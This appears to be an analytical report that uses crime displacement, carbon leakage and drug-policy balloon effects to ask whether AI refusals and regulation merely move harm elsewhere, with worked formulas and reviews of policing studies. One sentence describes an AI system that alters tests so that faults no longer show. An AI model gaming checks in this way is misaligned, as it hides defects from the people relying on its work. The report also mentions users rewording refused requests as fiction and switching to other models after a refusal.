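# Crime displacement, carbon leakage and balloon effects as analogies for AI safety interventions

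## What it means for blocked harm to move, and how it is measured

Displacement occurs when an intervention blocks a harm and causes it to reappear at another place or time, against another target, by another method, in another form or through another actor. Criminologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly as crime that moves round the corner from a policed street. Climate economists study a similar effect called carbon leakage, and drug policy researchers speak of a balloon effect. People who work on AI safety now have the same worry, since a company that refuses a dangerous request may only be sending the user to a competitor.

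In December 2004 the police department of Camden, New Jersey, put extra uniformed patrols on a set of troubled street corners for seven weeks. Ratcliffe and Breen's *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (2011) compared the seven weeks after the patrols with the seven weeks before. Recorded violence, burglary, vehicle crime and drug offences fell by 44% on the patrolled corners. They fell by 24% in the surrounding streets, where crime might have been expected to move, and by 8% in the rest of the city.

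Suppose a country taxes the carbon dioxide from its cement kilns. Emissions at home fall, but builders may buy cement from an untaxed neighbour, whose kilns then burn more fuel. Similarly, if a plane sprays a coca field with herbicide, the farmer, or another farmer in the next valley, may clear forest to plant more coca.

The AI case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) dates the request to mid-October 2025. The same user later asked for help polishing a status report on what appeared to be that campaign in progress, as OpenAI recounts in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, suggesting that the operation had gone ahead without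 ChatGPT.

The question in all four cases is how much of the harm the intervention blocked came back somewhere else, and whether anything outside the target also improved.

### Six ways to move, and one way to spread

In *Anticipated Consequences*, Niall Hamilton-Smith, then a researcher at the British Home Office, sets out what he calls the standard typology, which has six forms. The table pairs a crime example of each form with an invented AI counterpart. Most of the crime examples are adapted from his paper or from Barnes's *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (1995).

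| What changes | Crime | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | New street lights go up and thieves work a darker area | A banned user opens an account with another company |
| Time | A burglar who cannot work at night works by day | A propagandist waits until a company relaxes its election-season checks |
| Target | A robber who finds no elderly victims robs younger people | A fraudster turns to victims whose language the filters handle badly |
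| Method | Householders fit better door locks and the burglar forces a window | A user rewords a refused request as fiction |
| Type of offence | A robber takes up petty theft | A user who cannot get help with malware asks for help with a romance scam |
| Offender | One dealer goes to prison and another takes the corner | One developer withholds a product and a rival sells it |

Not everybody accepts the last row. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police forces, uses "displacement" only for changes made by the same offender, and in *Defining Displacement* it calls the arrival of a new offender "replacement". The distinction is sensible for studying how offenders decide, but it matters little for judging whether an arrest reduced drug sales, because a new dealer on the same corner sells as much as the old one did. The wider definition is the useful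 one here, especially because people fear that when a single AI developer slows down, another will take its place.

How long to watch for displacement is also open to dispute. Barnes describes a study of burglars that counted a man as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day as the one he had to abandon. He also imagines young offenders who rob convenience stores because alarms and better safes deterred an older generation from burgling banks, and he is willing to call this "generational" displacement. He points out that displacement can look impossible or inevitable depending on the definition, so any figure for it needs a stated time window.

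An intervention can also reduce harm outside its target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Hamilton-Smith gives the example of the University of Surrey, where crime fell in a car park without camera coverage after the university installed cameras to cover three others. The researcher who studied the scheme supposed that thieves had assumed the cameras covered everything.

In climate policy, the leakage rate is the rise in emissions that a policy causes outside the regulated region, divided by the fall it causes inside. If a tax removes 10 million tonnes at home and adds 2 million abroad, the leakage rate is 20%. In drug policy, the balloon effect is the movement of drug growing, production or trafficking to new areas when enforcement targets the old ones. The name comes from the way a balloon squeezed at one end bulges at the other. The image describes the direction of movement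 well enough, but it also implies that the total amount stays constant, as the air in a balloon does. Whether this is true of coca has to be measured.

The displacement share is the most convenient number for comparisons across the fields. It is the harm that reappears elsewhere because of an intervention, divided by the harm blocked at the target. A leakage rate is a displacement share for emissions.

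### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists had argued about displacement for decades before they had a standard way to put a number on it. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* *Activity*, supplied one, the weighted displacement quotient, which they tried out on 21 burglary schemes in northern England. It takes three areas. The target area (A) receives the intervention. The catchment area (B), which many authors call the buffer, is the untreated area near the target in which researchers look for displacement or diffusion of benefits. The control area (C) lies further off and registers whatever is happening to crime in general. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period during or after:

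quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The numerator is the change in the catchment area relative to the control area, and the denominator is the change in the target area relative to the control area.

Suppose that a police operation reduces incidents in the target area from 100 to 70, while incidents rise from 50 to 56 in the catchment area and stay at 200 in the control area. The numerator is 56/200 − 50/200, or 0.03, and the denominator is 70/200 − 100/200, or −0.15, so the quotient is −0.2. The operation blocked 30 incidents and 6 moved to the catchment area, so the displacement share is 20% and the net reduction is 24 incidents.

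A negative quotient suggests displacement, and its absolute value is the displacement share for the monitored area. At −1 the operation has had no net benefit, and below −1 it has done net harm. A positive quotient suggests diffusion, and above 1 the neighbouring areas have benefited more than the target area.

Bowers and Johnson interpret the quotient only when the intervention worked in the target area, because otherwise there is no reduction in crime that could have been displaced. During the patrols in Camden, violent crime on the patrolled corners rose by about as much as it did across the city, so the denominator was almost zero and the quotient came out at −108.5. That value would normally indicate extreme displacement, but violent crime in the surrounding streets fell by more than half in the same weeks. Vehicle crime fell so steeply in the rest of the city that both the target and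 the catchment area did badly by comparison. The numerator and denominator were therefore both positive, giving a quotient of 2.3. Ratcliffe and Breen read this as strong diffusion, though Bowers and Johnson's rule excludes it because the target area had not improved relative to the rest of the city.

Their before-and-after figure for the four kinds of crime combined is sounder, because the target area did improve. The quotient of 0.69 means the diffusion was about two thirds the size of the direct effect. But they think it highly likely that bored or unsupervised officers wandered out of the small target area into the streets around it. If so, some of the measured diffusion came from the officers' presence in those streets.

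### When the harm that moves is worse

The worked example counts incidents, but some incidents do more harm than others. If each of the 6 displaced incidents does five times as much harm as one of the 30 that the police prevented, the operation blocks 30 units of harm and displaces 6 × 5 = 30 units, so the net gain is zero. The displaced share is 20% by number of incidents and 100% by harm.

Robert Barr and Ken Pease introduced the distinction between benign and malign displacement in 1990, as Barnes recounts. Displacement is malign when the new harm is worse than the one blocked, and benign when it is milder. Hamilton-Smith suspected a benign case in the English town of Burnley, where criminal damage rose during a project to secure houses against burglary. He attributed part of the rise to failed break-ins, which damaged houses but left nothing stolen.

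Displacement can be malign or benign for reasons other than severity. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also counts it as malign when crime concentrates on fewer victims or shifts to more vulnerable ones, and as benign when crime spreads thinly over many victims or moves from a residential street to a remote one. It also calls displacement benign when less crime is displaced than prevented, such as 50 offences for every 100 prevented. This last usage combines how much crime moved with how harmful each displaced offence is. The two are better kept separate, because one does not determine the other. If each of the 6 displaced incidents in the example did three times the harm, the displacement would be malign, but the operation would still prevent a net 12 units of harm.

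Displacement cancels the gain from an intervention when the displaced incidents become more harmful by a factor of one divided by the share that moves. If a fifth of the incidents move, they must be five times as harmful to cancel the gain, and if a twentieth move, they must be twenty times as harmful. A twentyfold increase is hard to imagine for burglary, but not for harms that range from a nuisance to a mass-casualty attack, so a small displacement share is much less reassuring for those harms.

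### Compared with what, and out to where

The 30 blocked incidents are an estimate of the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the operation. The quotient uses the control area to estimate this second quantity, the counterfactual, so the displacement share depends heavily on how crime changed there. If crime in the control area had risen from 200 to 220, with the target and catchment counts unchanged, the catchment area would have been expected to go from 50 to 55 on its own. Only 1 of its 56 incidents would then be attributed to displacement, and the displacement share would drop to 2.5%. If crime in the control area had fallen to 180 instead, the share would be 55%.

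The same difficulty is worse for emissions abroad and coca in the next valley. Foreign cement output changes with foreign construction, and coca planting changes with the price of the leaf, even without a carbon tax or aerial spraying. To calculate a leakage rate, an economist must first estimate what emissions would have been without the tax.

The boundary of the catchment area matters as much. Ratcliffe and Breen explain that a catchment area that is too large includes crime unrelated to the operation, while one that is too small lets displaced crime move into the control area, where it distorts the result in two ways. Suppose that in the original example another 12 incidents had moved further away, and that this alone raised the control area's count from 200 to 212. The true displacement share would then be 18 out of 30, or 60%, but the formula gives 8%. It doesn't count the 12 incidents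 as displaced, and it treats them as a general rise in crime, which makes the target area look better than it was and the catchment area look almost normal.

In Camden, the evaluators set the boundaries of the catchment area, where they would look for displaced crime, by asking police officers how far an offender would be likely to travel. They then checked the answer against a map, which showed a river on one side and marshes and a park on others. They note that a catchment area need not border the target area, since a dealer driven from one housing project may cross an industrial district to reach the next. The method is careful, but it makes the test for displacement depend partly on the officers' beliefs about where crime moves.

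Displacement is also hard to detect when the study area is very wide. Hamilton-Smith warns that a handful of displaced offences is lost in the normal variation of a whole city's crime, and the wider the area, the more other causes affect it. Evaluators also tend to design studies to detect the main effect, and *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a policing experiment in Minneapolis as its example, argues that such designs are poorly suited to finding displacement. Some displaced harm would not appear on any map. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes in *The Evidence on Displacement* that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that shares no data, or turn to internet fraud, which is hard to detect, or to shoplifting, which shops seldom report. Barr and Pease, quoted by Barnes, concluded that no research had convincingly shown that total displacement does not occur,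 and added, "Nor can this be shown."

Displacement can't strictly be ruled out, since there is always another place to look for it. But diffusion of benefits can also extend beyond the area studied, and the fact that some displacement may go unmeasured is not evidence that the unmeasured amount is large. The systematic reviews cover how often researchers find displacement where they do look.

### The terms on the AI side

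This report distinguishes two kinds of harm from AI, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance of dissidents and fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Misalignment is behaviour that no person directed and that departs from what the AI system's developers or users intend. For example, an AI system assigned to repair faulty software is misaligned if it instead alters the tests so that the faults no longer show.

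A mitigation is a measure meant to reduce either one. For example, developers monitor what users do, ban accounts, limit who may use the strongest systems and train models to refuse certain requests. A person blocked by a misuse mitigation may look for a substitute, which is another target, method, supplier or AI model that serves the same purpose. The switching cost is the time, money, skill and risk involved in the move.

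The most commonly mentioned substitute is an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded and run outside its developer's control, so the developer cannot ban a user who has a copy. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a security consultant, Matt Brown, who found commercial models over-cautious about his work and used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his own propane tank. Switching required suitable hardware and some expertise. A tally of people who leave for open-weight models after a new restriction would include him, but a displacement share should not, because his switch moved no harm.

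The counterfactual is missing for the campaign against Takaichi. Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and a refusal can prevent at most the uplift that the refused model would have given. The refusal blocked almost nothing if the planners wrote an equally good plan by themselves, but it blocked something if their plan was clumsier or slower, even though the campaign went ahead. The boundary is also hard to set. OpenAI's evidence of what happened after the refusal comes from status reports that the user brought back to ChatGPT for editing. If he had taken them to another model, the company's records would have ended with the refusal.

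## What theories of offenders, markets and developers predict

### Motive and opportunity

The oldest reason to expect displacement is the belief that addiction, poverty or upbringing gives some people a lasting need to steal, so a stronger lock only changes which house they enter. Criminologists sometimes call this the hydraulic view because it treats crime like water under pressure. On this view, the number of motivated offenders determines the total amount of crime, prevention changes only where it happens, and the displacement share is 100%.

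Thomas Reppetto set out the early case for worrying about displacement in *Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon* (1976), which Weisburd and Green cite when they describe the orthodoxy that later criminologists attacked. The worry applies especially to situational crime prevention, which uses locks, lighting, cameras and similar measures to make particular crimes harder. Hesseling observes that such measures do not try to alter the root causes of crime. Barnes describes how critics used displacement to argue for "social" or "corrective" programmes, which would cost more and be harder to run but would address offenders' motives. The critics could cite research that found offenders to be mobile, versatile and quick to change their habits, but they had few measurements of displacement itself. Gabor reported in *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981) that evaluators had neglected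 the subject and that the few existing studies had many methodological problems.

Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed the main alternative in the 1980s. They argued that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, though often hastily and with poor information. Blocking one opportunity displaces crime only if the offender knows of another that still seems worth the trouble. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security, and commuters who can no longer speed on their usual road won't switch to a less convenient one to do so.

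The criminologist Nick Tilley asks whether crime would rise if everybody removed their locks and alarms. Almost anyone would say yes, and if so, existing locks and alarms must prevent some crime without displacing it. This is a good argument that security as a whole displaces less than 100% of the crime it blocks. But the share could still be 90%, and a single new lock may only send the burglar next door.

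In interviews that Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would seek another target if something prevented an intended burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up crime for the day. The share of blocked burglaries that reappear could be higher or lower than 43%, because some burglars who look for another target will find nothing suitable, and some who go home will break into a house the following week. A defender of the hydraulic view could therefore argue that the burglars who didn't seek another target were only waiting, but would have to explain why bad luck would put off someone with a fixed need to steal.

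John Eck proposed in 1993 that offenders are less likely to use an opportunity the further it is from the places they routinely visit, such as home, work and the routes between them. They know less about distant streets, so offending there takes more effort and carries more risk. Eck's hypothesis, called familiarity decay, implies that displaced crime should appear mostly near the area targeted by the intervention, and that there should be less of it when the nearby streets offer nothing suitable. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing extends the idea to methods and targets, since offenders prefer the ones they already know how to handle. By the same reasoning, a blocked AI user should find it much easier to switch to another company's chatbot than to an open-weight model that they have to install and run themselves.

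Crime also clusters at a few corners and addresses year after year, and David Weisburd and Cody Telep argue that features of these places help to produce it. If so, offenders who lose one such place can carry on nearby only if another place there has the same features. Paul and Patricia Brantingham distinguish crime generators, such as railway stations, whose crowds happen to include some thieves, from crime attractors, such as streets known for their drug markets, where offenders go intending to commit crimes. Thefts at a generator are mostly unplanned, so there is little reason to expect them to move.

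Theory gives conflicting predictions for crime attractors. Offenders may have few equally good places to move to, which would limit displacement. But the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing considers displacement into the immediate surroundings particularly likely, because the offenders came to offend and already know the area. It also describes a marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, that police closed. People claimed that the trade had moved to a second market, but closer inspection showed that the second market sold heroin and that none of the marijuana dealers had appeared there.

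The two views can be right about different people. The Center expects addicts and career criminals to look for alternatives and opportunists to give up. This matters when a determined few do most of the harm. If nine in ten would-be offenders give up, and the tenth, who would have done half the harm, carries on elsewhere, the displacement share is 10% by number of offenders and 50% by harm. No single offence has become worse, but the intervention has mostly stopped the people who would have done the least harm. An AI refusal could fail in the same way if it deterred curious users and sent committed ones to another model.

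### Deterrence and discouragement

Limited knowledge and patience explain why crime might not move, but not why it would fall in unprotected places. In 1994 Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd proposed two mechanisms for this diffusion of benefits. In the first, deterrence, offenders know that the risk has risen but are unsure where, overestimate the intervention's reach, and avoid places it doesn't cover. The University of Surrey car park that the intervention didn't cover would be an example, if the researcher was right about what the thieves assumed.

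Discouragement depends on effort and reward. Suppose a thief walks along a street trying car doors, and half the owners who leave their cars unlocked start locking them. He must now try twice as many doors, on average, to find an unlocked car. Even if he judges his chances correctly, he may give up on the street, which also protects the owners who still leave their cars unlocked.

The benefit of deterrence outside the target area should fade as offenders learn where the cameras or patrols end, whereas the benefit of discouragement can last as long as the locks do. Displacement and diffusion can also happen together. After a burglary-prevention project, offenders may avoid houses well beyond the treated streets but break into the cars parked outside them. A researcher who counted only burglaries would record diffusion, while one who counted all crime might find no change.

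### What rivals replace in a market

The theories so far concern what a blocked offender does next. When the crime is a sale, the customers remain after the seller has gone, and other sellers may serve them. How much those sellers supply depends on prices.

Suppose police shut down a supplier who sold 100 kilograms of a drug each month. Buyers compete for what is left and the price rises. Let S be the slope of the rivals' supply, meaning the extra kilograms they sell for each dollar added to the price, and let D be the absolute slope of demand, the kilograms that buyers give up for each dollar. The price stops rising when the two responses together fill the gap. If it has then risen by P dollars,

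S × P + D × P = 100, so P = 100 ÷ (S + D)

The rivals' extra sales are S × P, so the share of the lost output that they replace is

S ÷ (S + D)

With S = 3 and D = 1, the price rises by 25 dollars. Rivals sell 75 kilograms more and users buy 25 kilograms less, so the displacement share is 75%. Because rivals sell more at a higher price, the operation makes them richer even though it reduces drug use.

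If buyers insist on the same quantity at any price, D is zero and rivals replace all the lost supply. They also replace nearly all of it when S is very large, because newcomers can enter at the going price. Removing a supplier who held most of the market leaves few rivals to expand, which makes S small. Rivals need months to plant crops or recruit couriers, so S is smaller just after a raid than a year later. But buyers also change their habits slowly, and the formula doesn't show which of the two adjusts more. Colombian coca data, covered in a later section, give some evidence on how growers respond.

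This simple model cannot produce diffusion of benefits, because the displacement share always lies between zero and one. To add deterrence, suppose the raid also frightens the rivals into offering 100 kilograms less at any given price. The gap is now 200 kilograms and the price rises by 50 dollars, which leads the rivals to supply 150 kilograms more. After subtracting the 100 that fear removed, their sales grow by 50, and the displacement share falls from 75% to 50%. Diffusion would require their sales to shrink, which happens only if fear removes more than 300 kilograms, three times what the police seized.

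When an AI company withdraws a service, S is large if its competitors can serve the extra users at little additional cost. An open-weight substitute that anyone can copy would make S even larger.

### Carbon and the price of fuel

A carbon cap acts on the buyer, so the same algebra applies with the roles reversed. Suppose a capped region stops burning 100 barrels of oil a day. The unsold oil pushes the world price down. For each dollar that the price falls, producers pump S fewer barrels and buyers outside the cap burn D more. The fall in price is again 100 ÷ (S + D), and the share of the saving that others burn is

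D ÷ (S + D)

With S = 3 and D = 1, this comes to 25%. If every barrel causes the same emissions wherever it is burned, 25% is also the leakage rate. If oil owners sold everything they have at whatever price they could get, S would be zero and the entire saving would leak away.

The two formulas add up to one when the slopes are the same in both, which is roughly true if the country that acts is small. If a small producer closed wells yielding 100 barrels a day, rivals would replace 75 of those barrels, but if a small consumer cut its use by 100 barrels a day, others would burn only 25 more. The balloon effect and carbon leakage can therefore differ in size even in the same market, and a large displacement share for attacks on supply is a reason to expect a small one for reductions in demand.

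Leakage can occur through the cement trade described earlier as well as through the fuel price. Both channels make leakage positive, and economists who simulate climate policies usually obtain positive rates. A later section compares these rates with observed ones.

Kathy Baylis, Don Fullerton and Daniel Karney showed in *Negative Leakage* (2014) that a carbon tax can also reduce emissions among producers who do not pay it. In their model, two sectors share a fixed stock of labour and capital. A tax on carbon in the first sector makes its product more expensive, so some customers switch to the second, which raises emissions there. But the taxed firms also replace carbon with labour and capital, for instance by installing more efficient machinery. This draws labour and capital away from the second sector, which reduces its output and emissions.

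Two elasticities decide which effect is larger. One, σU, measures how readily customers switch between the products when relative prices change. The other, σX, measures how readily the taxed firms switch from carbon to labour and capital. In the simplest version of the model, the percentage change in the untaxed sector's emissions is

a × c × (σU − σX) × t

where a is the taxed sector's share of all labour and capital, c is carbon's share of its costs, and t is the percentage rise in the carbon price it pays. Leakage is negative when σX is larger than σU. If a is 0.3, c is 0.1, σU is 0.5, σX is 1 and the carbon price rises by 10%, emissions in the untaxed sector fall by 0.15%.

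The mechanism is sound, but it requires a resource that both sides want and neither can quickly get more of. Workers change industries more easily than countries, so the mechanism is more plausible for a tax on one domestic sector than for a national tax with foreign competitors. The model also omits the fall in the world fuel price. Total leakage would be negative only if the drain on labour and capital outweighed the effects of both that fall and the switch by customers.

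### When a safety rule lowers safety

In the market models, blocked activity moves to a competitor. A rule can also change what a firm's own supplier does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this possibility for companies that build AI products in stages.

Their model has a general-purpose developer, which creates an AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a use such as summarising doctors' notes. The developer moves first and chooses how much to invest in safety and in performance. The specialist sees the result and can add to either but cannot reduce them. Each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds. Customers pay more for a safer or better-performing product, and the firms divide the revenue in an agreed proportion. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one firm or both. The firms either comply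 or drop out, and if one drops out, neither earns anything.

An earlier version of the paper includes a simple case with safety alone. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and the two firms split it equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 units, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each firm earns a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist adds all 0.49 units and keeps a profit of only about 0.005, which is still better than dropping out. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. The final product has a safety level of 0.49, slightly lower than without the rule.

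Safety effort is what moves here. Under the rule, the specialist adds 0.24 units of effort and the developer removes 0.25, so the offset is about 104%. A lower floor can reduce safety more. In the same example, the developer gains by withdrawing its effort at any floor above 0.375. At a floor just above that level, the specialist adds 0.125 units and the developer removes 0.25, so the offset is nearly 200% and the product loses a quarter of its safety. The simple market formula cannot produce an offset above 100%.

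When performance is included in the model again, Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level backfires whenever both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. The proof covers cases in which work on safety lowers the cost of performance, leaves it unchanged, or raises it up to a limit. They also simulated 49,686 games, using three bargaining methods, in which the firms could renegotiate their revenue shares after learning of the rule, and some rules still backfired.

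Laufer uses restaurants as an analogy in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). If the law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but placed no duty on their suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own checks.

Whether a safety floor backfires depends on where it is set and whom it binds. Laufer and colleagues show that, in the safety-only case, a floor for the specialist at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because any product that reaches the market must meet it. A rule that binds only the developer cannot backfire either. Nor can a floor reduce safety if customers would not have paid for any without it. The range of floors that backfire also narrows as the specialist keeps more of the revenue. If the developer receives only a fifth, that range is between 0.45 and 0.5 in the example. *Proceedings of the National Academy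 of Sciences* published the paper in July 2026. The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, leaves out these conditions.

Rules on both firms can do much better. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety in the example doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could not reach this outcome just by promising to, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would profit from doing less than it had agreed, and the developer would foresee this. The rule makes the promise credible. Rules on both firms can still backfire if they are weak and fall mainly on the specialist.

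Laufer says the economic model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It also includes only one developer. With competition, a specialist left with almost no profit would have good reason to switch to a rival whose AI model had more safety built in, and the threat of losing customers might stop the first developer from reducing its safety effort. Laufer and colleagues leave the effects of competition for later work. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an AI model to a task, sometimes weakens its safety, a possibility their economic model rules out.

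The most doubtful assumption may be that safety is a single quantity which either firm can supply. Laufer notes that a specialist cannot easily identify vulnerabilities inherited from the base model. If the specialist could not make up the shortfall and the regulator could tell, the specialist would have to drop out. The developer would then earn nothing, which gives it a reason to keep investing in safety. But if the regulator's test missed the inherited flaws, the specialist could pass with a product less safe than the floor requires, and even a demanding floor might backfire.

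## Systematic reviews of crime prevention projects

Theories of offending are consistent with almost any result, from a displacement share of 100% to a fall in crime outside the target. Since the 1990s, criminologists have tried to narrow this range by collecting evaluations of many projects.

### How often evaluators saw displacement

In 1993 John Eck reviewed 33 studies and found substantial displacement in only three. Hesseling reviewed 55 studies a year later, and 40% of them reported no displacement. Both had to rely largely on what each evaluator chose to report. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, started with more than 200 published evaluations of situational crime prevention and kept the 102 that had looked for displacement or diffusion of benefits. They left out projects built around targeted police work. Two reviewers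 independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" either effect, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. Many evaluators had looked at several areas or kinds of crime, so the 102 evaluations yielded 574 examinations. The reviewers recorded displacement in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down 572 of the examinations by what changed.

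| What changes | Examinations | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Reviewers saw displacement in 26% of examinations. This figure doesn't measure the share of crime that moved, because an examination counts as one case of displacement whether 2 of 100 blocked burglaries moved to the next street or 90 did. If every examination concerned the same amount of blocked crime, and half of it moved wherever reviewers saw displacement, the average share displaced would be 13%. If only a tenth moved in those cases, the average would be 2.6%.

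The near tie between displacement and diffusion is also weaker evidence than it looks. Crime in any small area goes up and down for reasons unrelated to the projects, so evaluations of projects with no effect on their surroundings would still find some apparent displacement and about as much apparent diffusion. The tie also depends on the examinations of place, where diffusion was more common than displacement (100 to 62), because displacement was more common in the other 300 examinations (84 to 52).

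There is little evidence on those other forms. Displacement to a different time was found at the highest rate, but evaluators examined it only 31 times and may have looked for it mainly where they already suspected it. They examined changes of method, the closest match to an AI user who rewords a refused request, 49 times. The table has no row for new offenders who replace the old ones.

Guerette and Bowers had enough data in 13 of the 102 evaluations to compare the change nearby with the gain at the target, using the weighted displacement quotient. When crime moved to a neighbouring area, it offset only part of the gain on average, and diffusion was somewhat more likely than displacement. These 13 evaluations are the review's only direct evidence on the displacement share, and they cover only one form of displacement.

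### How much crime changed nearby

In *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed police work in areas smaller than a city, including patrols, crackdowns and problem-oriented policing, in which officers diagnose a recurring problem and design a response to it. They found 44 evaluations with crime counts for a catchment area, but only 16 had usable counts for a target, a catchment and a control area. They combined these 16 in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

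For the target area and the catchment area in each study, they calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (crimes before ÷ crimes after) in the area ÷ (crimes before ÷ crimes after) in the control area

An odds ratio above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area. In the example from the first section, crime fell from 100 to 70 in the target area, rose from 50 to 56 in the catchment area and stayed at 200 in the control area. The odds ratio is 1.43 for the target area and 0.89 for the catchment area. A catchment ratio below 1 suggests displacement, and one above 1 suggests diffusion.

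Some studies had several results to choose from because the evaluators had counted several kinds of crime or monitored several catchment areas. Bowers and colleagues therefore ran the analysis with the result most favourable to the project from each study, then with the least favourable, and then with 1,000 random mixtures. Across the mixtures, crime fell significantly in the target areas. It also fell slightly in the catchment areas, but that fall could be due to chance.

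| Studies | Number | Target odds ratio | Catchment odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable results | 16 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Least favourable results | 15 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Randomised trials | 5 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other designs | 11 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Other designs, if crime fell at the target | 5 | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Problem-oriented or community policing | 6 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Extra officers | 8 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
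| Large target areas | 7 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Medium target areas | 6 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Small target areas | 3 | 1.30 | 1.08 |

No group has a catchment average below 1, so these studies give no sign that crime generally moves to neighbouring areas. The evidence for diffusion is weaker, because the catchment ratio is significantly above 1 only for the most favourable results, the randomised trials and the other studies in which the project had worked. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the benefits of problem-oriented policing spread more than those of extra officers. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals overlap and some projects belong to both groups.

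Arrests could also explain why crime fell nearby, since a jailed robber cannot commit robberies on the next street. Bowers and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they point out that situational projects, which mostly do not work by jailing people, had given a similar result.

Most of these studies would miss crime that moved further than the neighbouring streets. Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, therefore reviewed 43 studies of interventions in medium-sized and large areas, none of them randomised. In the 20 studies they could pool, crime fell in the target areas, and they found no significant displacement or diffusion overall. Large target areas help here because their crime counts already include any crime that moves around within them. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, evaluators of the New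 Deal for Communities, a British regeneration programme, saw diffusion in 23% of 383 surrounding zones and displacement in 2%. However, regeneration changes a neighbourhood in more ways than a patrol does.

The largest of these reviews covers hot spots, the corners, blocks and addresses where crime concentrates. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) collected 65 studies containing 78 tests of extra police attention at such places. The evaluators reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder in 62 of the tests. The average effect was between 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, depending on how the reviewers grouped the studies. Under the formula they used to convert crime counts, this equals an odds ratio of about 1.25, within the range Bowers and colleagues found for target areas.

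Evaluators looked for displacement or diffusion in 46 of the 78 tests. The journal version of the review, *Hot spots policing and crime reduction* (2019), pools 40 of them and reports a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits. The individual results vary widely, and by the usual measure, 99.8% of that variation comes from something other than sampling error. In Sacramento, crime appeared to move into the two blocks around the patrolled hot spots. In the English city of Peterborough, patrols by uniformed civilian staff seemed to reduce crime within the surrounding 50 metres. In Bogotá, which the next section covers, more property crime appeared to move than the extra patrols had prevented. Because the results vary so much, the average is a poor guide to how a new project would affect nearby areas.

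Problem-oriented policing reduced crime at the hot spots more than extra patrols or enforcement did, as the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, notes in its summary of the review. Randomised trials showed smaller effects at the target than studies with other designs did. Bowers and colleagues had found the reverse, but with only five trials. 3ie, which catalogues impact evaluations, has low confidence in the reviews by Bowers and colleagues and by Telep and colleagues, and high confidence in the one by Braga and colleagues.

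Braga and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2017. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of extra patrols in police beats, precincts and entire jurisdictions. Evaluators have to determine whether such patrols reduce crime before they can measure displacement.

### What could bias the results

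Vote counting, which tallies the studies for and against displacement, gives a careful trial the same weight as a rough comparison. A few of the evaluations that Guerette and Bowers counted also gave no data to support what they reported about displacement or diffusion. The count depends, too, on what evaluators examine. Of the 44 studies that Bowers and colleagues collected, 39% reported displacement and 43% reported diffusion. But the result for diffusion is unknown in 52% of the studies, mainly because the evaluators had not examined it, while the result for displacement is unknown in 7%. Vote counting can therefore err in either direction. Defenders of the reviews reply that the pooled effect sizes, which do not depend on vote counts, also show little displacement nearby.

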